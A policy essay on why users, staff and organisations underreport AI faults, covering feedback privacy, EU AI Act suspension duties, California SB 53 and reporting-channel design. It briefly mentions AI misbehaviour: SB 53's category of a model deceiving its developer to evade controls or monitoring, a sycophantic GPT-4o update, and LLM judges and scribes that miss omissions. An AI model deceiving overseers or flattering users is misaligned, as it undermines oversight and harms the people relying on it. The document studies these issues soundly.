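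Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours when Keep Activity is off. If the user sends feedback, it may keep the conversation for up to three years, although it disconnects the data from the user's account. People who turn the setting off presumably care more than most about privacy, and they give up the most privacy by reporting a mistake. In the decision rule, the longer retention raises d, the harm from exposing private data.

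Feedback can also weaken a user's control over deletion. Anthropic deletes an ordinary chat from its systems within 30 days of the user deleting it, and OpenAI does the same unless it has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. When a user deletes her activity, Google doesn't delete the chats that human reviewers have reviewed.

The companies have a good reason to want the context, because a wrong answer about pensions may depend on something the user said twenty messages earlier. Engineers who see only the last reply might not be able to reproduce the error, but they probably don't need the bank statement. OpenAI's arrangement is slightly narrower in its Playground, where developers test models. A thumbs-down there lets the developer choose whether to share the conversation up to that point, including files.

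The woman could protect herself by opening a new chat, asking only the pension question, and rating the answer if the chatbot repeats the mistake. That takes more effort, and the error might not recur. If she uses Gemini with Keep Activity off, it might not protect her, because her feedback would include the earlier chat if it was less than a day old.

Feedback from a work account may also include an employer's information. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Feedback on Anthropic's commercial products has the same five-year limit, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*. An employee who pastes in a confidential contract and dislikes the summary may reasonably decide not to press the feedback button.

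### Can a report cost someone their account?

The companies reserve the right to act on what they find in a conversation. OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* says the company monitors its services through automated detection, user reports and human review, and may restrict accounts as a result. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company usually responds to a problem in ChatGPT with a warning or a blocked reply, and bans accounts for egregious behaviour in very limited circumstances. Google's reviewers also check chats for violations of its terms. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the chat for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven.

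These rules let companies penalise people for what they do with a chatbot, but they aren't evidence that any company has closed an account because of a thumbs-down. The woman with the pension question has broken no rule, so she has little reason to fear losing her account.

Someone who discovers that a chatbot will help with a prohibited task is in a weaker position, because they have usually asked for that help. None of the three companies promises in its feedback instructions to overlook a violation it finds in a rated conversation. American pilots have something closer to that promise when they report an honest mistake to NASA. Anthropic and Google do separate feedback from the user's identity at some stage, which should make a penalty less likely, but this privacy measure doesn't waive the penalty.

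Staying silent doesn't hide the conversation either, because OpenAI's automated tools check prompts, replies and uploads whether or not anyone complains. Suppose those tools would find a certain violation 30% of the time, and reporting the conversation would raise the chance to 35%. If the user values the account at 1,000, the report adds 50 to d. A user who forgets about the automated checks might attribute the full 35% risk to the report, add 350 instead, and keep quiet needlessly.

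Besides using the thumbs-down, users can report conversations that may break OpenAI's terms or the law, either inside ChatGPT or through a web form. According to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*, people can report someone else's shared conversation without signing in. This option helps bystanders more than users whose own chats went wrong.

Some users worry about their data rather than punishment. In the OpenAI forum thread *Thumbs up/down appear = Conversation used for training?*, o.auth had turned off training but worried that OpenAI was using the conversations anyway because the thumbs up and down buttons still appeared. Another user replied that the buttons stay visible when training is off. Their presence was no cause for concern, but pressing one may allow the training o.auth wanted to avoid.

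Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, surveyed 354 American adults who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each participant rated the effect of four of nine privacy controls. The ability to delete conversations or accounts made people most willing to use a chatbot, while many found it hard to understand how opting out of training worked. Better explanations may not be enough, because participants often doubted that the controls would do what the company promised.

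The survey was about sharing feelings, so it can't show how many people avoid reporting faults for the same reasons. But a user who doubts that deleted data is really deleted is unlikely to be much reassured by a promise to separate feedback from a user ID.

### When the evidence is illegal to keep

If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic, merely possessing it may be illegal, and so may submitting it as evidence. Saving a copy, as a careful user does for most faults, could therefore have serious legal consequences. Longpre and colleagues, who compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, describe this as a strict-liability problem, meaning that a person can commit an offence without intending any harm.

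A user who takes a screenshot to prove the fault makes a second copy of the output, and attaching it to a report creates a third. The law varies between countries, so users can't safely assume that good intentions are a defence. A promise to leave the user's account open wouldn't remove the legal risk, because an AI company can't waive criminal law.

Only one of the 12 systems, the AI Incident Database, gave reporters guidance on this material. Child safety organisations told the researchers that a general reporting form could end up distributing illegal images. They recommended that users send the details to specialist bodies, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A separate report could then identify the responsible model to others without including the prompt or the image.

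### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues found five problems with the existing systems for reporting AI flaws. People couldn't find the right channel or tell which flaws it accepted, the forms asked for inconsistent information, organisations shared too little of what they received, and there was hardly any guidance on illegal material. The researchers used these findings to build FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting form.

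The longest of the 12 forms, from the security project MITRE ATLAS, had 53 fields, but only 15 were compulsory. Counting every field exaggerates the minimum effort, though a nervous user may give up after seeing the full list. The number of compulsory fields ranged from 4 on OpenAI's bug bounty form to as many as 20 on the form run by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports: Anthropic's form, the AI Incident Database and the CERT Coordination Center, which handles software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's and Google's forms did not.

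FLARE-AI starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the third question stops the normal report and gives the user guidance on where to go instead. This avoids spreading the material, but the developer may not hear about the fault unless the user also sends a separate report of the kind the child safety organisations suggested.

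The other two answers determine which questions come next. If the woman with the pension question says nobody has been harmed and an attacker couldn't use the mistake, she won't have to answer questions about attackers. She must complete six fields and can fill in up to about 30. Once she names the chatbot, the form links to the policies that might apply and suggests where to send the report.

She can then send the report to several recipients at once, choosing from dozens of AI developers, security agencies and public databases. It is in a format that their computers can read, so she doesn't have to retype it for each one. She can also download it without identifying herself or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers, and decide later whether to send it to anyone.

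Some details of the form reduce the reporter's exposure. The team renamed the "Policy violations" field "Potential policy violations" because reviewers thought the original name implied that the reporter had done something wrong. It also made contact details optional. But developers wanted to identify the exact session so they could find it in their logs. A session identifier might also lead them to the user's account, which would make a report without a name much less anonymous than it looks.

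The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. The rest came from incident databases, safety organisations, bodies that coordinate responses to security flaws, bug bounty platforms, and policy and other groups. None of the organisations represented ordinary users. Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting flaws they had already found. These tests can catch confusing wording, but they can't show how well a teacher or a nurse could use the form.

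The academics asked whether FLARE-AI was for everyday users or experts, and the team decided to serve both. It defined technical terms and let people answer "unknown" when they couldn't identify the system. Longpre and colleagues leave for future research whether these changes lead more people to report flaws.

FLARE-AI doesn't address service loss. It can make reporting easier and reduce some of the exposure, and by sending a report to the right people it may raise p, the chance that something changes. These effects help users who want the fault fixed. But a higher p deters people who like the fault, as it did the first wheelchair user, and an easier form may not make up for that.

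Suppose, with made-up figures, that a user values the fix at 5 and the feature they would lose at 50. A better form raises p, the chance that a report leads to the fix, from 0.2 to 0.5 and cuts the combined burden of effort and exposure from 10 to 2. The value of reporting still falls, from 0.2 × (5 − 50) − 10 = −19 to 0.5 × (5 − 50) − 2 = −24.5.

Choosing who receives the report could help this user a little. Someone who wants to warn others without losing a feature could send the report to a public database but not to the developer. The developer might still read it there, so this would reduce p, but not to zero.

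### The reasons people give

Most of the recorded reasons for not reporting AI flaws come from experts. Many AI researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they hadn't known about reporting channels, particularly OpenAI's and Anthropic's, or hadn't known which one to use for a given flaw. Security researchers worried that long forms would discourage people from reporting. If AI researchers can't find the right form, ordinary users probably can't either, and many may not know that such forms exist.

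The public databases contain little information about ordinary users because so few people contribute to them. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that four named people had submitted about half of the 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024, and anonymous contributors another 15%. Newspapers and technology sites were the leading sources, so the database mostly contains failures that journalists had already covered.

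Agarwal and Nene suggest that fear of privacy breaches may discourage reporting. They inferred this from the design of the databases, which are voluntary and offer no reward, and didn't ask users. Their guess is plausible, but it is also plausible that hardly anyone who gets a wrong answer about pensions thinks of it as an "AI incident".

None of these studies asked ordinary users whether they had kept quiet about a flaw because they liked what it allowed. The motive is plausible, since jailbreak developers openly said they kept iPhone flaws from Apple for this reason, and a chatbot user might feel the same about a missing usage limit or a restriction that doesn't work. But the jailbreak developers were a few experts with rare knowledge. A chatbot user may assume that thousands of others have found the same gap and that the company already knows, so saying nothing would hardly feel like hiding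 it.

A survey that directly asked users whether they had left a fault unreported because they liked its effects would probably get too few admissions, particularly if the AI company ran it. Researchers could instead give half the respondents a list of four ordinary reasons for not reporting a fault, and the other half the same list plus "I liked what the fault let me do". Respondents would say only how many reasons applied, not which ones. If the first group averaged 1.9 reasons and the second 2.0, about 10% of people would have had the extra reason. The survey should include only people who remember noticing a fault, since everyone else had nothing to report.

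Complaints about a repair could also show which users had noticed the malfunction. If the rail company fixed its chatbot and passengers wrote in to ask where their refunds had gone, the company could check how many of them had reported the problem earlier. It would have to be careful about accusing the rest of concealment, because some, like the first passenger, would have believed they were entitled to the money.

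## Organisations that must suspend an AI system when they report a risk

Under European Union rules that start to apply in December 2027, a hospital or employer that reports a risk in certain AI systems will have to stop using the system when it makes the report. By contrast, someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down can keep using the chatbot.

The rules are part of the EU's AI Act and cover "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include AI in robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts CVs for recruiters, and credit scoring. The organisation that supplies a system is its provider, and an organisation that uses it in its own work is a deployer. People who use AI only in their private lives are not deployers, so they have none of these duties.

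### What Article 26(5) requires

Article 26(5) requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system in line with its instructions and gives them two separate duties to report (European Commission, *Article 26*).

If a deployer has "reason to consider" that using an AI system as instructed may result in the system presenting a risk, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national product safety regulator) without undue delay. It must also suspend use of the system, even if nobody has been harmed.

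The other concerns serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies one must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This part of the article doesn't mention suspension, but a serious incident will usually also be a reason to think the system presents a risk. An injury caused by staff ignoring the instructions might be an exception.

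Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, investigate them and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later findings about the incident's cause.

| Duty | Who acts | Deadline | Must the deployer stop using the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a possible risk, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Without undue delay | Yes |
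| Report a serious incident, Article 26(5) | Deployer | Immediately | Only if the risk duty also applies |
| Report a serious incident, Article 73 | Provider | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Not automatically |

Not every fault counts as a risk. Springlex's *Procedure at national level for dealing with AI systems presenting a risk* shows that the Act defines risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The Act also uses a test from EU product law, which requires the danger to exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. The deployer needs only a reason to think the system may exceed that limit, not proof that it does.

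### When the duties start

Article 26 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as CV-sorting software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

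The EU has postponed the rules that determine which AI systems are high-risk. Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems, is in a different chapter, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* still gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. Providers therefore seem to have a reporting duty that applies to few or no systems until December 2027.

Many older systems will be exempt from both articles. If a system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act will generally apply only if its design later changes significantly. A private hospital could keep using such a system for years with no duty to suspend it, and could buy another unit of the same model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption might also make a provider reluctant to carry out a major repair, because a significant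 design change would bring the system under the full rules.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*).

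Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), deployers would have 24 hours to report a serious incident. If the provider didn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer would take over the provider's obligations. The draft doesn't discuss the duty to suspend.

Guidance on Article 26 itself may take longer. The 2026 amendments require the European Commission to write it but set no deadline. In May 2026, the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described guidelines on deployers' obligations as future work. Such guidelines aren't binding, so only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "reason to consider" means.

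### A hospital with a doubt

Suppose that in 2029 a private hospital uses new software to sort chest scans so that radiologists read the most urgent first. In one month, a radiologist finds two lung tumours in scans the software had marked as routine. This might be bad luck, since no such software is perfect, or an update may have made the software worse at spotting one kind of tumour. The hospital could find out more by paying a radiologist €5,000 to re-read 500 old scans.

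On a strict reading of Article 26(5), the two tumours might already be reason enough to suspend the software. If the hospital isn't sure, the re-reading could settle the question. If it showed a clear pattern of missed tumours, the hospital would have to report the risk and switch the software off. Radiologists would then read scans in the order they arrived. The hospital would pay for extra shifts, and some patients with urgent conditions would wait longer for a diagnosis.

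To put made-up figures on this, say the suspension would cost the hospital €120,000, including the harm from those delays. Finding the fault early is worth €100,000 to the hospital, mostly in avoided injuries and compensation. If the chance of finding a pattern is 30%, re-reading the scans is worth

0.3 × (100,000 − 120,000) − 5,000 = −€11,000

so the hospital is better off not looking.

Without the duty to suspend, the hospital could keep the software running and have a second radiologist check every scan marked as routine. If those checks cost €30,000 and kept €80,000 of the benefit, the re-reading would be worth 0.3 × (80,000 − 30,000) − 5,000 = +€10,000. The hospital would investigate because it could respond to a malfunction in a cheaper way than suspending the software.

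A car owner who complains to a regulator about a defect keeps the car during the investigation, but a hospital that reports a risk from its AI software would lose the software before the provider or the authority had examined the fault. The hospital also couldn't predict how long the loss would last, because Article 26(5) doesn't set out when a deployer may start using the system again. An authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of a provider's serious incident report, but those measures may not settle whether the software is safe to use.

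The article has no exception for cases where stopping is more dangerous than carrying on, as stopping could be for users of the recalled Philips breathing machines. A hospital might argue that software which misses a few tumours but speeds up most urgent diagnoses poses a reasonable and acceptable danger, and so doesn't present a risk in the legal sense. That argument is sensible, but relying on it would be legally risky until the Commission or a court clarifies the law.

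This incentive not to investigate is an inference from the rule's wording. No deployer has had to comply with the rule yet, so there can't be evidence of how hospitals respond. The effect may also be small compared with the underreporting already common in hospitals.

An employer with faulty CV-sorting software would lose less by suspending it, because recruiters can read CVs themselves, though slowly. But the employer would also gain less from finding the fault, because most of the harm falls on applicants who never get an interview and rarely learn why. The Commission's draft guidance gives a recruitment system that excludes people because of their ethnicity or gender as an example of a serious incident. An employer may not discover such an incident if it never compares the rejected applicants with the successful ones.

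### What pushes the other way

Avoiding the re-reading could itself break the law, because deployers have to monitor their systems. An authority might also judge whether the hospital had "reason to consider" the system a risk by what a competent hospital would have concluded from the two missed tumours. If so, not having done the re-reading would be a poor defence, especially if the radiologist had raised the problem in an email.

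Applied Operations Protocols' *Deployer Obligations Apply* gives the maximum fine for breaching Article 26 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher figure for most companies and the lower figure for smaller ones. National governments decide how far authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital may have less to fear than a private one. When setting a fine, an authority must consider whether the organisation itself reported the infringement, so even a late report has some value.

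Suppose that the hospital in the example has a 20% chance of being found out if it ignores a real fault, and that these fines and damages would then total €500,000. With a 30% chance that the fault is real, the expected cost of ignoring the doubt is 0.3 × 0.2 × €500,000 = €30,000. That is more than the €11,000 the hospital saved by not looking, so it should now re-read the scans. With these figures, it should do so whenever the chance of being found out is above about 7%.

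An organisation that hides a fault in a widely used AI system may have a fairly high chance of being found out. Another organisation could report the same fault, and investigators might then ask who else had noticed it. Under the EU AI Act, deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them, and anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. For many high-risk systems, including CV-sorting software, deployers must also tell people when AI helps make decisions about them, so a rejected applicant would at least know there was an AI system to complain about.

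Doctors also care about their patients, and a hospital where they have a say will put a much higher value on finding the fault. If it values finding the fault at €300,000 instead of €100,000, the re-reading is worth a net €49,000 before penalties. I expect doctors' concern for patients to matter more than fines in most hospitals, though such concern will matter less in a recruitment department that never meets the people its software rejects.

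### Staff who keep AI to themselves

Hospital managers can only act on doubts they hear about. The radiologist who found the two tumours may like the software and know that reporting them could mean weeks of longer shifts for the whole department. If the radiologist says nothing, the managers may believe they have no reason to suspend the software. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but those people may be the ones who rely on the system most.

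Surveys show that many employees hide something about AI at work, usually that they use it. The best-known is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It found that 57% of employees hide their use of AI and present AI-generated work as their own.

That wording covers both tidying up an email with a chatbot without mentioning it and the much more serious case of a consultant submitting a chatbot's report under their own name. Neither person has necessarily noticed a fault in the chatbot, so the 57% doesn't measure how often users withhold fault reports.

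The same study also found that about two-thirds of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The lack of checking suggests that many errors go unnoticed, as they seem to in chat logs. Employees were willing to admit AI mistakes in a survey, but the 56% figure doesn't show whether they had told their employer.

Employees who hide their use of AI may therefore also hide its faults. An employee who isn't supposed to use a chatbot can't easily tell the IT department that it invented a clause in a contract, because the report would reveal the forbidden use. The employer might then discipline the employee and block the chatbot. In the decision rule, the discipline is part of d and the loss of the chatbot is part of L.

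A slightly later 2025 survey of office workers by Ivanti, a company that sells IT management software, found that about a third of those who used generative AI at work hid it from their employer. The most common reason they gave was that they liked having a secret advantage, and others feared for their jobs. Workers with a secret advantage could lose it if their employer found out, even if they kept the tool, because the advantage depends on colleagues not knowing about it.

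Neither survey asked whether people had noticed an AI error and kept quiet to avoid losing the tool. Employers could learn something about this when they approve a chatbot they had banned. If staff then report more errors per hour of use, fear of admitting that they used it was probably part of why they had reported fewer before. If reports of serious errors stay rare even though staff catch plenty of minor ones, staff may be afraid of losing the chatbot, or serious errors may just be uncommon.

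### Reporting to California without suspending anything

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, imposes a duty to report without a duty to suspend. Since January 2026, it has required the state's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for AI developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Developers must generally report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Members of the public do not have to report, and those who do can keep using the model.

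The law covers very few faults. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and an incident has to be one of the following:

- someone tampers with or steals the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury,
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm,
- the developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury, or
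- the model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A hospital in Sacramento couldn't use this route to report software that had missed two tumours, nor could an employee use it to report a chatbot that invented a contract clause, however powerful the model. The people most likely to see a qualifying incident work for the developers, and SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation if they raise concerns about catastrophic risks. This protection, like the one NASA's system gives pilots, reduces the penalty for reporting but doesn't guarantee that a service will stay available.

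A report to the state doesn't oblige the developer to withdraw the model, so a member of the public has little reason to stay silent for fear of losing it. But someone who wants the model withdrawn may see no point in reporting. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year of the incidents it has reviewed, which may not show how many reports came from the public.

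## Designing AI reporting channels that do not punish the reporter

Under EU rules, a hospital that reports a risk has to switch off the AI system, and a chatbot user who reports a bad answer may hand over the whole conversation. Both consequences result from choices about how the reporting channel works, and a provider, an employer or a regulator could choose differently.

The table below lists the main options and the part of the decision rule each one changes: service loss (L), exposure (d), effort (c), reward (r) or the chance that a report has an effect (p).

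| Design | What it changes | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Working substitute | Lowers L | Provider |
| Advance notice | Lowers L | Provider, which runs the old system for longer |
| Export of data and history | Lowers L | Provider |
| Temporary access to an older version | Lowers L | Provider, for every version it keeps |
| Restricting only the faulty function | Lowers L | Users, who do that part by hand |
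| Independent intake | Lowers d | Taxpayers, or providers through a levy |
| Removal of identity | Lowers d | Engineers, who get less detail |
| User-selected excerpts | Lowers d, raises c a little | Users, in time |
| Limited protection from account penalties | Lowers d | Provider, and other people if someone abuses it |
| Direct questions to users | Lowers c | Users, in interruptions |
| Log sampling and monitoring | Needs no report | Provider, and everyone whose data it reads |
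| Outside audits | Needs no report | Buyer, regulator or provider |
| Payment | Raises r | Provider, or organisations that pay fines |
| Visible follow-up | Raises p | Whoever runs the channel |

Most proposals for AI reporting channels focus on the effort of reporting and the reporter's exposure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) comes closer than most to addressing service loss. It argues that reporting systems may work better for risks that reporters share an interest in reporting, or when combined with safe harbours or other incentives. A user whom a safe harbour protects from punishment can still lose the product.

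### Keeping the user served

The most direct way to lower L is to provide a working substitute before taking the faulty system away, as some carmakers do with loan cars. For AI, the substitute is usually another model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company names a replacement when it schedules a Claude model for retirement, and advises customers to test the replacement on their own tasks well before the retirement date. Testing matters because a new model can be better overall but worse at the one thing a customer needs. The GPT-4o protesters, for example, wanted the old model back even though they had GPT-5.

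Anthropic also gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. On 23 November 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire from its API on 22 January, 60 days later. This policy covers planned retirements, which make room for newer models. It doesn't guarantee 60 days when a model turns out to be dangerous, and it probably shouldn't, because that would expose users to the fault for two more months. Notice works best for faults that people can safely work around while they switch to another model.

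Exports help people take their work with them. Anthropic's business customers can download a spreadsheet of their usage by model, which shows which applications still depend on an old model. That is useful to a company with many applications, but the spreadsheet doesn't include the history or settings that would make a new product feel familiar. A fuller export would include past work, templates and corrections in a format that a competitor's product can read. Providers may resist this because it makes leaving easier.

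Sometimes the best substitute for a faulty model is an older version. OpenAI dealt with the sycophantic GPT-4o update by restoring an earlier one, so users kept the service without the worst of the fault. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its app, and to API customers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not promise the same for other models, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number.

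In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring a model back, but it doesn't give anyone access in the meantime. Anthropic also published a pilot support page for people changing models, after Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for such guidance in an interview before its retirement.

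Someone who goes back to an older version to avoid a new error may also lose a year of safety repairs, so temporary access to that version needs an end date and a list of known problems.

The provider can often avoid replacing the product by restricting only the faulty function. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a tool that drafts medical notes. Its developers made narrow repairs in response to clinicians' comments. When the tool attributed a father's psychiatric problems to the patient, for example, they rewrote the instructions it used to tell speakers apart. Error reports fell from 78.6% of the feedback in September to 30% in December, but this change in share doesn't show how far the error rate fell, because satisfied users may have started sending comments.

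A narrow restriction fails when nobody can tell where the fault begins and ends. OpenAI's routing of sensitive messages was narrow in principle, but it also affected many harmless messages.

### Making a report safer to send

The best-known proposal for AI reporting channels deals mostly with outside researchers. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers, and shared infrastructure to send each report to every company it affects. Their later reporting form, FLARE-AI, puts much of the standard reporting and shared infrastructure into practice.

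*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* points out that disclosure programmes usually deal with one flaw at a time, so they can miss a pattern that is visible only across hundreds of small complaints. Ordinary users mostly see small faults, so combining their reports may matter more than the quality of any single report.

It also matters who receives the report. A provider can repair the fault quickly, but it can also ignore the report. An outside body can bring legal or media pressure, but it has no logs and can't repair anything. An organisation that uses the product, such as a hospital, can put pressure on the provider as a customer, but it also employs the reporter, so a junior doctor may not see it as very independent.

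*Beyond Training* (2026) argues that AI needs investigators who are separate from both operators and regulators, as aviation has, because operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. California's channel for reporting critical safety incidents is at least independent of developers, and it requires very little information. According to Counsel Stack's text of the law, a report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

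An independent body can remove names before it passes a report on. EU aviation law combines mandatory reporting with removal of the reporter's identity and protection from punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends this combination as a model for AI. The paper also favours replacing free text with categories broad enough that each contains many reports. A label like "medication error, outpatient clinic" protects the doctor, but it won't help an engineer discover which phrase confused the software. The paper therefore proposes giving people who are reproducing a fault more detail than the public.

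Letting users choose which excerpts to send would help the divorcing woman who asked the pension question. She could highlight her question and the answer, see what the company would receive, and leave out her bank statement. The excerpt might omit the message that caused the error, so engineers would need a way to ask for more, and she would need a way to refuse. Some faults would go unexplained, but the company would know about them.

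*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed that companies make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts for good-faith research, offer appeals, and reinstate anyone penalised wrongly. In January 2026, the bug bounty platform HackerOne launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing, and to support researchers if someone else does, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

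Ordinary users need slightly different protection, because they usually find faults by accident and sometimes while breaking a rule. A provider could promise not to close an account over anything in a reported excerpt, as long as the user reported the fault promptly, stopped using it and wasn't trying to hurt anyone. The provider could still act on other evidence.

Without those conditions, someone could run a scam for six months and file a report on the day a warning arrives. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and tells people who disagree about good faith to look to common practice in security research. People who find a fault by accident at home have no such common practice to look to, so they would need a way to appeal to someone outside the company.

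### Finding faults without waiting for volunteers

Even with safer channels, very few people may report problems. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied feedback on an AI scribe, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. The 470 doctors in a large American hospital system used it for 50,123 appointments and left written comments on 467 of them. Most of the doctors, 415, left no comments, and one left 151. That doctor may well be the sleep specialist whose many comments made sleep medicine look like a particular weakness of the product.

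We can't tell from their silence whether the other 415 were satisfied or afraid. Dai and colleagues point out that doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Asking a random sample of doctors directly would give a more balanced picture. The app could ask after one note in 50 whether any medicine or dose was missing, much as a checklist prompts patients to mention side effects. Doctors will click through the question if it appears too often, and a doctor who fears losing the tool can still answer no.

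Sampling logs doesn't depend on anyone's answer, but it is weak at detecting omissions. Usually, a second AI model reads the transcript and the note and looks for errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested such judges on pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%.

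Results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. Even the better of two such methods caught only 36.9% of notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. The other caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

People also remain important for detecting a broader range of faults. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. Those incidents presumably included many outages, which monitors find easily, so detecting subtle errors in what a model writes may depend on people even more.

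Monitoring also intrudes on the privacy of people who never reported anything. Companies can replace names with codes, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that logging user data still raises privacy concerns, and research on re-identification attacks suggests codes aren't enough. A provider can reduce the harm by sampling few conversations, deleting them quickly and keeping reviewers out of account enforcement, because people will start hiding things from the monitor too if reviewers can close accounts.

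Outside auditors can avoid much of this by using recordings without real patients. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. One note listed half the paracetamol dose the doctor had stated. In Ontario, evaluators gave two simulated recordings to companies bidding for a government contract. The tools of 12 of the 20 approved companies recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026).

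The error count depends heavily on the auditor's standard. Fox and colleagues re-reviewed a sample of possible errors and upheld 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. A provider that pays for its own audit could pick the instruction that suits it, so buyers should insist on seeing the instruction.

### Payment and visible follow-up

Payment can persuade people with rare knowledge to report what they know, as bug bounties do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that financial incentives played a role in 27% of its cases, even though rewards were rarely available. It suggests giving AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, perhaps 10–30%. Ordinary faults rarely lead to fines, so the provider would have to pay for those reports directly.

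Paying for reports could attract a flood of them from people hoping for money. Paying only for confirmed faults would discourage most of these people, although someone would still have to read the remaining reports. A provider shouldn't punish users for honest mistakes, because they often can't tell an error from an odd but correct answer. It can reasonably exclude someone who fabricates evidence.

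An easier step would be to tell the reporter when someone has confirmed the fault, and again when the repair is ready. The American consumer finance regulator goes further by forwarding complaints to the bank concerned, which has to respond. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* warns that this system concentrates on individual complaints. Academics have found worrying trends in the data, but the paper reports no known enforcement or new law that came from them.

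Providers should deal with service loss before they show users that reports lead to fixes, because users who expect to lose more than they gain from a fix are less likely to report a malfunction if they think the provider will act on it. A user who receives the message "Thanks to your report, we have removed this feature" may well stop reporting.

### When a system is too dangerous to keep running

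Measures that protect reporters can put other people at risk. If an AI scribe omits doses, keeping it running helps the doctor get home on time but endangers patients. A provider therefore can't promise every reporter that the service will continue unchanged, but it can promise that its response will match the fault and that users won't have to bear the whole burden of that response.

| Fault | Example | Response | What users get |
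|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | A chatbot formats tables badly | Repair it in an ordinary update | Notice of any change they might dislike |
| Minor but hard to undo | An assistant sometimes deletes drafts for good | Switch off that function | The rest of the product, and backups |
| Serious, but people can catch it in time | A scribe leaves out doses | Restrict the function, warn all users, check past work | The rest of the product, and help with the missing part |
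| Serious, and irreversible or hard to catch | Software sends wrong doses straight to a pump | Withdraw it from everyone at once | A substitute, or compensation if none exists |

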